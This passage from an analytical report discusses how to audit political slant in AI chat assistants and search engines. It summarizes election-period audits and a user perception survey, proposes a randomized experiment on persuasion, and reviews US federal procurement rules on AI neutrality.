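| Silent updates | replace the model behind an unchanged name | the published score may describe a version no longer in use |

System prompts have the clearest measured effect, both in Anthropic's test and in a large survey where Americans perceived less slant when researchers told models to be neutral. An audit that omits the product's system prompt may therefore make the product look more slanted than it is, or less slanted if the prompt encourages strong opinions.

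The evidence is mixed on whether an assistant that searches the web inherits the slant of its search results. Damião and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which could not in their tests. On American political issues, Copilot's choice of topics closely resembled that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. But in Europe, Bing mentioned the radical right more than any other political group, and they report the same pattern for ChatGPT but not for Copilot. Because the two assistants differ in much besides search, a cleaner test would put the same questions to one model on the same day with search on and off.

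Memory could matter a great deal, because models adapt to a user's stated politics and memory can supply those politics without the user restating them. Timoneda's scripted conversations, in which users revealed a view in passing, come close to this situation. The Swedish election study by Bruinsma and colleagues collected about 148,000 texts from models with no user history. Bruinsma describes adding that history as a next step in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

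In the 26-model audit, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano scored about three points apart on the progressive axis of SapplyValues. If a product routed half its political questions to each, an auditor who tested only the larger model would misjudge the product's average score by about 1.5 points.

An unannounced update may also explain part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's shift on the Compass between two rounds of that audit. Auditors can detect such drift by repeating a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and recording the date and model version each time.

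### Search engines and assistants before two elections

Damião and colleagues published their audit in March 2026, but the data come from the weeks before the June 2024 European Parliament election and the November 2024 American presidential election. The researchers built bots that typed queries into an ordinary browser and scrolled through the results as a person would. The bots searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland, Portugal and 15 American counties, and collected 4,358 pages of results. The researchers also gathered about 200 answers from Copilot and ChatGPT, some by hand and some through the API.

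The queries named no party or politician. Typical ones were "european parliament elections" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024". GPT-4o picked out the politicians, parties and political labels in each headline, web address or answer, and people checked the results. For Europe, the researchers sorted these into five groups, from radical left to radical right. For the United States, they also assigned issues such as immigration to the party whose voters considered them more important in surveys.

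The main measure is a group's share of all political mentions minus its share in a benchmark. If a group has 20% support in the polls but receives 50% of the mentions, it is overrepresented by 30 percentage points. Google overrepresented the radical right by about 30 points compared with the polls, 32 points compared with the 2019 election results, and 17 points compared with media coverage. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right compared with polls and past election results, but not compared with media coverage. Whether ChatGPT was biased towards the radical right therefore depends on whether its mentions should match electoral support or media coverage.

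In the United States, Google's results mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83% of its results on political issues concerned topics that mattered more to Republicans. Without the economy, the figure was 62%, so much of the skew came from a single topic that matters to nearly everyone. ChatGPT's choice of issues more closely matched their importance to the whole population. The paper's discussion groups ChatGPT with Google as emphasising Republican topics, which fits poorly with its own comparisons. The politics of the county a bot searched from made no notable difference to how often each party came up. This result covers only location, because every bot started with a fresh browser and no search history.

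These figures measure visibility, so a headline warning against a far-right party counts the same as one praising it. Damião and colleagues accept this limit but point to evidence that visibility affects votes whatever the tone. The queries may also have favoured rising parties, since one query was about who would win. Political names were rare in some results, appearing in only 7% of Bing's for the European election, so a large share of the mentions can be a small number of headlines.

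There is much less evidence about assistants than about search engines. The European part has 128 answers, including refusals, or about 13 per assistant in each country. The paper gives the total number of answers as 205 in one place and 174 in another. Still, the audit shows why a questionnaire cannot replace a test of election information. ChatGPT can choose left-wing answers about taxes and still often name radical-right parties when a user asks about an election.

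### Slant as users see it

Counting names misses tone and emphasis, which readers may notice. In the survey mentioned above, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, comparing pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. When researchers told models to take a more neutral stance, respondents perceived less slant and reported more interest in using the models.

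Many Democrats also perceived the left lean, the opposite of what the hostile media effect would predict. The survey is therefore good evidence that a broad range of Americans saw the answers as left-leaning, which matters to a company that wants both sides to trust its product. The survey also found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. An auditor who wants to measure perception therefore cannot replace a survey of users with a benchmark that uses a model as judge.

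Readers' ratings of bias don't measure whether an answer is accurate. Some readers may see a correct answer about climate change as left-wing, or see an answer as fair because they don't know about an important fact it omits. The neutrality instruction seems to have worked by making the models use more ambivalent words. Such wording could make an answer seem fairer without changing which evidence it includes. To find out whether this happened, an auditor would have to check the facts and arguments in the answers separately from the ratings.

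### Whether slant changes what people think

A slant that users notice may influence them less than one they miss, so perceived slant is also a poor guide to persuasion. Damião and colleagues cite experiments in which search rankings that favoured one candidate shifted the voting intentions of up to 20% of undecided voters. Search engines return a ranked list of links, whereas an assistant gives a single answer, which users can question but may find harder to compare with other sources.

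The experiment by Wang and colleagues used a language model's output, but it measured how people label news articles, and people change such labels much more easily than their views on abortion or taxes. Measuring how a slanted assistant affects political views requires an experiment that assigns the slant at random and surveys people before and after they use the assistant.

### A sociotechnical audit of a chat assistant

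To test whether a moderate slant in a popular chat assistant changes its users' views on policy, an auditor could adapt the two-phase design that Lam and colleagues used for advertising. The auditor would recruit paid volunteers who already use the assistant, with similar numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and have them install a browser extension for four weeks.

In the first two weeks, the auditor only observes. The extension finds political conversations on the participant's own computer, removes names and sends the rest to the research team. The team scores the slant of each answer, then sends the same question several times through the API without the product's instructions, search or memory. The average difference in slant between the two sets of answers measures what the product adds. Switching memory off for a random half of the participants would show how much of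 that difference comes from memory.

Ordinary use would probably expose people to too little politics for an experiment. Someone who has five conversations a day has 70 in two weeks, and if one in a hundred is political, that averages less than one. In the second two weeks, participants therefore also complete six short tasks with the assistant on different policy issues, such as preparing for a discussion about rent control.

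The auditor assigns participants at random to a left-slanted group, a right-slanted group or an unslanted group. The extension adds an instruction to the participant's message only during the tasks. In the slanted groups, the instruction is to put the assigned side's arguments first and give them more space, without making false claims. The unslanted group gets an equally long instruction about formatting. Raters from both parties, who do not know which group an answer comes from, check that the slants are noticeable and about equally strong.

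The main outcome is the average of participants' opinions on the six issues, each scored from 0 (furthest left) to 100 (furthest right). The auditor measures it before the tasks, after them and a month later, since an effect that fades within days matters less than one that lasts. Other useful outcomes are whether participants noticed a slant, how much they trust the assistant, and whether they can state the best argument on each side.

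The number of people required in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. SD is the standard deviation of opinions, r is the correlation between people's opinions before and after, and d is the smallest difference between two groups that the auditor wants to detect. If SD is 25 points and r is 0.8, the formula reduces to 3,528 ÷ d². The last column of the table assumes that 61% of recruits finish, as in the advertising study.

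| Smallest difference to detect | People per group | Three groups | Recruits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points | 221 | 663 | about 1,100 |
| 2 points | 882 | 2,646 | about 4,400 |
| 1 point | 3,528 | 10,584 | about 17,400 |

An audit with 244 people, the number who completed the advertising study, would have about 81 in each of three groups and could reliably detect only differences of at least 6.6 points. An effect is easiest to detect by comparing the left-slanted group with the right-slanted one. If each slant moves opinions one point in its own direction, those two groups end up two points apart, and 882 people in each are enough to detect the difference. Detecting the effect of a single slant, by comparing one of those groups with the unslanted group, would take four times as many people per group.

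Dropouts could distort the result. If conservatives in the left-slanted group leave because the answers annoy them, the remaining participants will be more left-wing on average even if nobody changed their mind. The auditor should survey everyone who started the tasks, including those who stopped using the extension, and report the dropout rate for each group.

The design also allows a test of how the product reacts to its users. The slanted tasks may enter the assistant's memory and affect its answers to a participant's own political questions, which the extension does not alter. If those answers differ between groups, the product has carried the slant from the tasks into its other answers.

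Consent is the hardest ethical problem. Participants who know that some answers may be slanted will be more alert, so the experiment will probably underestimate the effect on ordinary users. Hiding the political purpose would make the test more realistic, but nobody can consent to political influence they don't know about. It seems better to disclose that the answers may be slanted, keep the direction secret until the end, and accept a smaller measured effect.

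Other safeguards compromise the study less. The auditor can avoid running it during election campaigns, keep the slant within the range that raters find in assistants already on the market, and give an independent ethics board the power to stop the study. At the end, participants should see which answers the extension changed and balanced versions of them. They should also get help deleting the task conversations and any memories the assistant saved from them.

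### Neutrality rules for federal purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires the language models that United States federal agencies buy to be politically neutral, but does not apply to the products that companies offer the public. The first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

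The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance of December 2025, repeats the principle without the example. It instructs agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to make compliance a condition of payment. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses, agencies may also request system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. The guidance does not set a passing score or define a political centre. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

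Agencies have turned this into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause that covers a system's default behaviour whether or not anyone intended a slant. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, initially stayed close to the order's wording. Its draft from early 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, repeated both principles and would have required contractors to disclose how a system routes requests between models and which web sources it uses.

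Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version, in effect since 19 October 2026, drops most of that language on neutrality. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the wording may change again. The Pentagon issued its own guidance one day after GSA's clause took effect. Harper reports that the guidance keeps both principles and provides templates that contracting staff can adapt to each purchase.

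| | Duty on neutrality | Testing | Changes to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget office guidance | no intentional encoding of partisan judgements | agencies may request the vendor's results | agencies should consider requesting updated documents |
| Energy Department clause | no systematic favouring of a party, ideology or viewpoint by default | the contractor tests, and checks compliance again each year | advance written notice |
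| Final GSA clause | "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers | the government may run its own automated tests | notice within seven days if bias materially increases |

Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The GSA clause gives the government the right to run its own tests, which partly addresses this criticism if agencies use that right and choose sound tests.

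### Audit evidence that would bear on the rules

A Political Compass score would be weak evidence under any of these texts. It records which questionnaire options a model picks, whereas the rules concern the answers that government staff and the public receive. It also cannot show that a developer intended a slant, since a model could acquire one from its training text. System prompts and training instructions are better evidence of intent. If a slant disappears when the auditor removes the system prompt, the prompt probably caused it. Even then, a slant that the developer openly documents may fall within the order's exception for judgements that users can readily see.

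Mirror-image requests fit the rules much better. The budget office and the Energy Department both name paired-prompt tests, and the Energy Department's ban on favouring a viewpoint by default comes close to requiring equal treatment. But to show systematic favouring, the auditor also has to report which side the model favoured in each failed pair.

The two principles can conflict when the evidence favours one side, as it does on the causes of climate change. An audit for these rules should therefore use paired prompts to test questions of value, use accuracy tests for questions of fact, and record whether factual errors favour one side. News labelling is relevant mainly when an agency buys a system to sort or monitor news.

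The auditor has to run any test on the system the agency will use. Agencies often buy through resellers, who may add their own instructions, filters or training, so a good score for the developer's model may not apply to the reseller's product. GSA's early draft addressed this by specifying tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Vought's guidance instead lets agencies request a list of the reseller's changes, which helps explain a slant but does not measure it.

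The duty to report an increase in bias requires a baseline and a way to tell a real change from chance. On a test like Anthropic's, with 1,350 pairs, a fall from 95% to 94% between two versions would be within the margin of error of about 1.7 points if the two sets of results were independent. Comparing the versions pair by pair would usually narrow that margin. Whether a statistically clear increase is also "material" is a separate judgement. Neither the budget office's guidance nor the Energy Department's clause requires evidence about effects on users, but a user audit could inform that judgement by showing how large a slant must be to change what users think.
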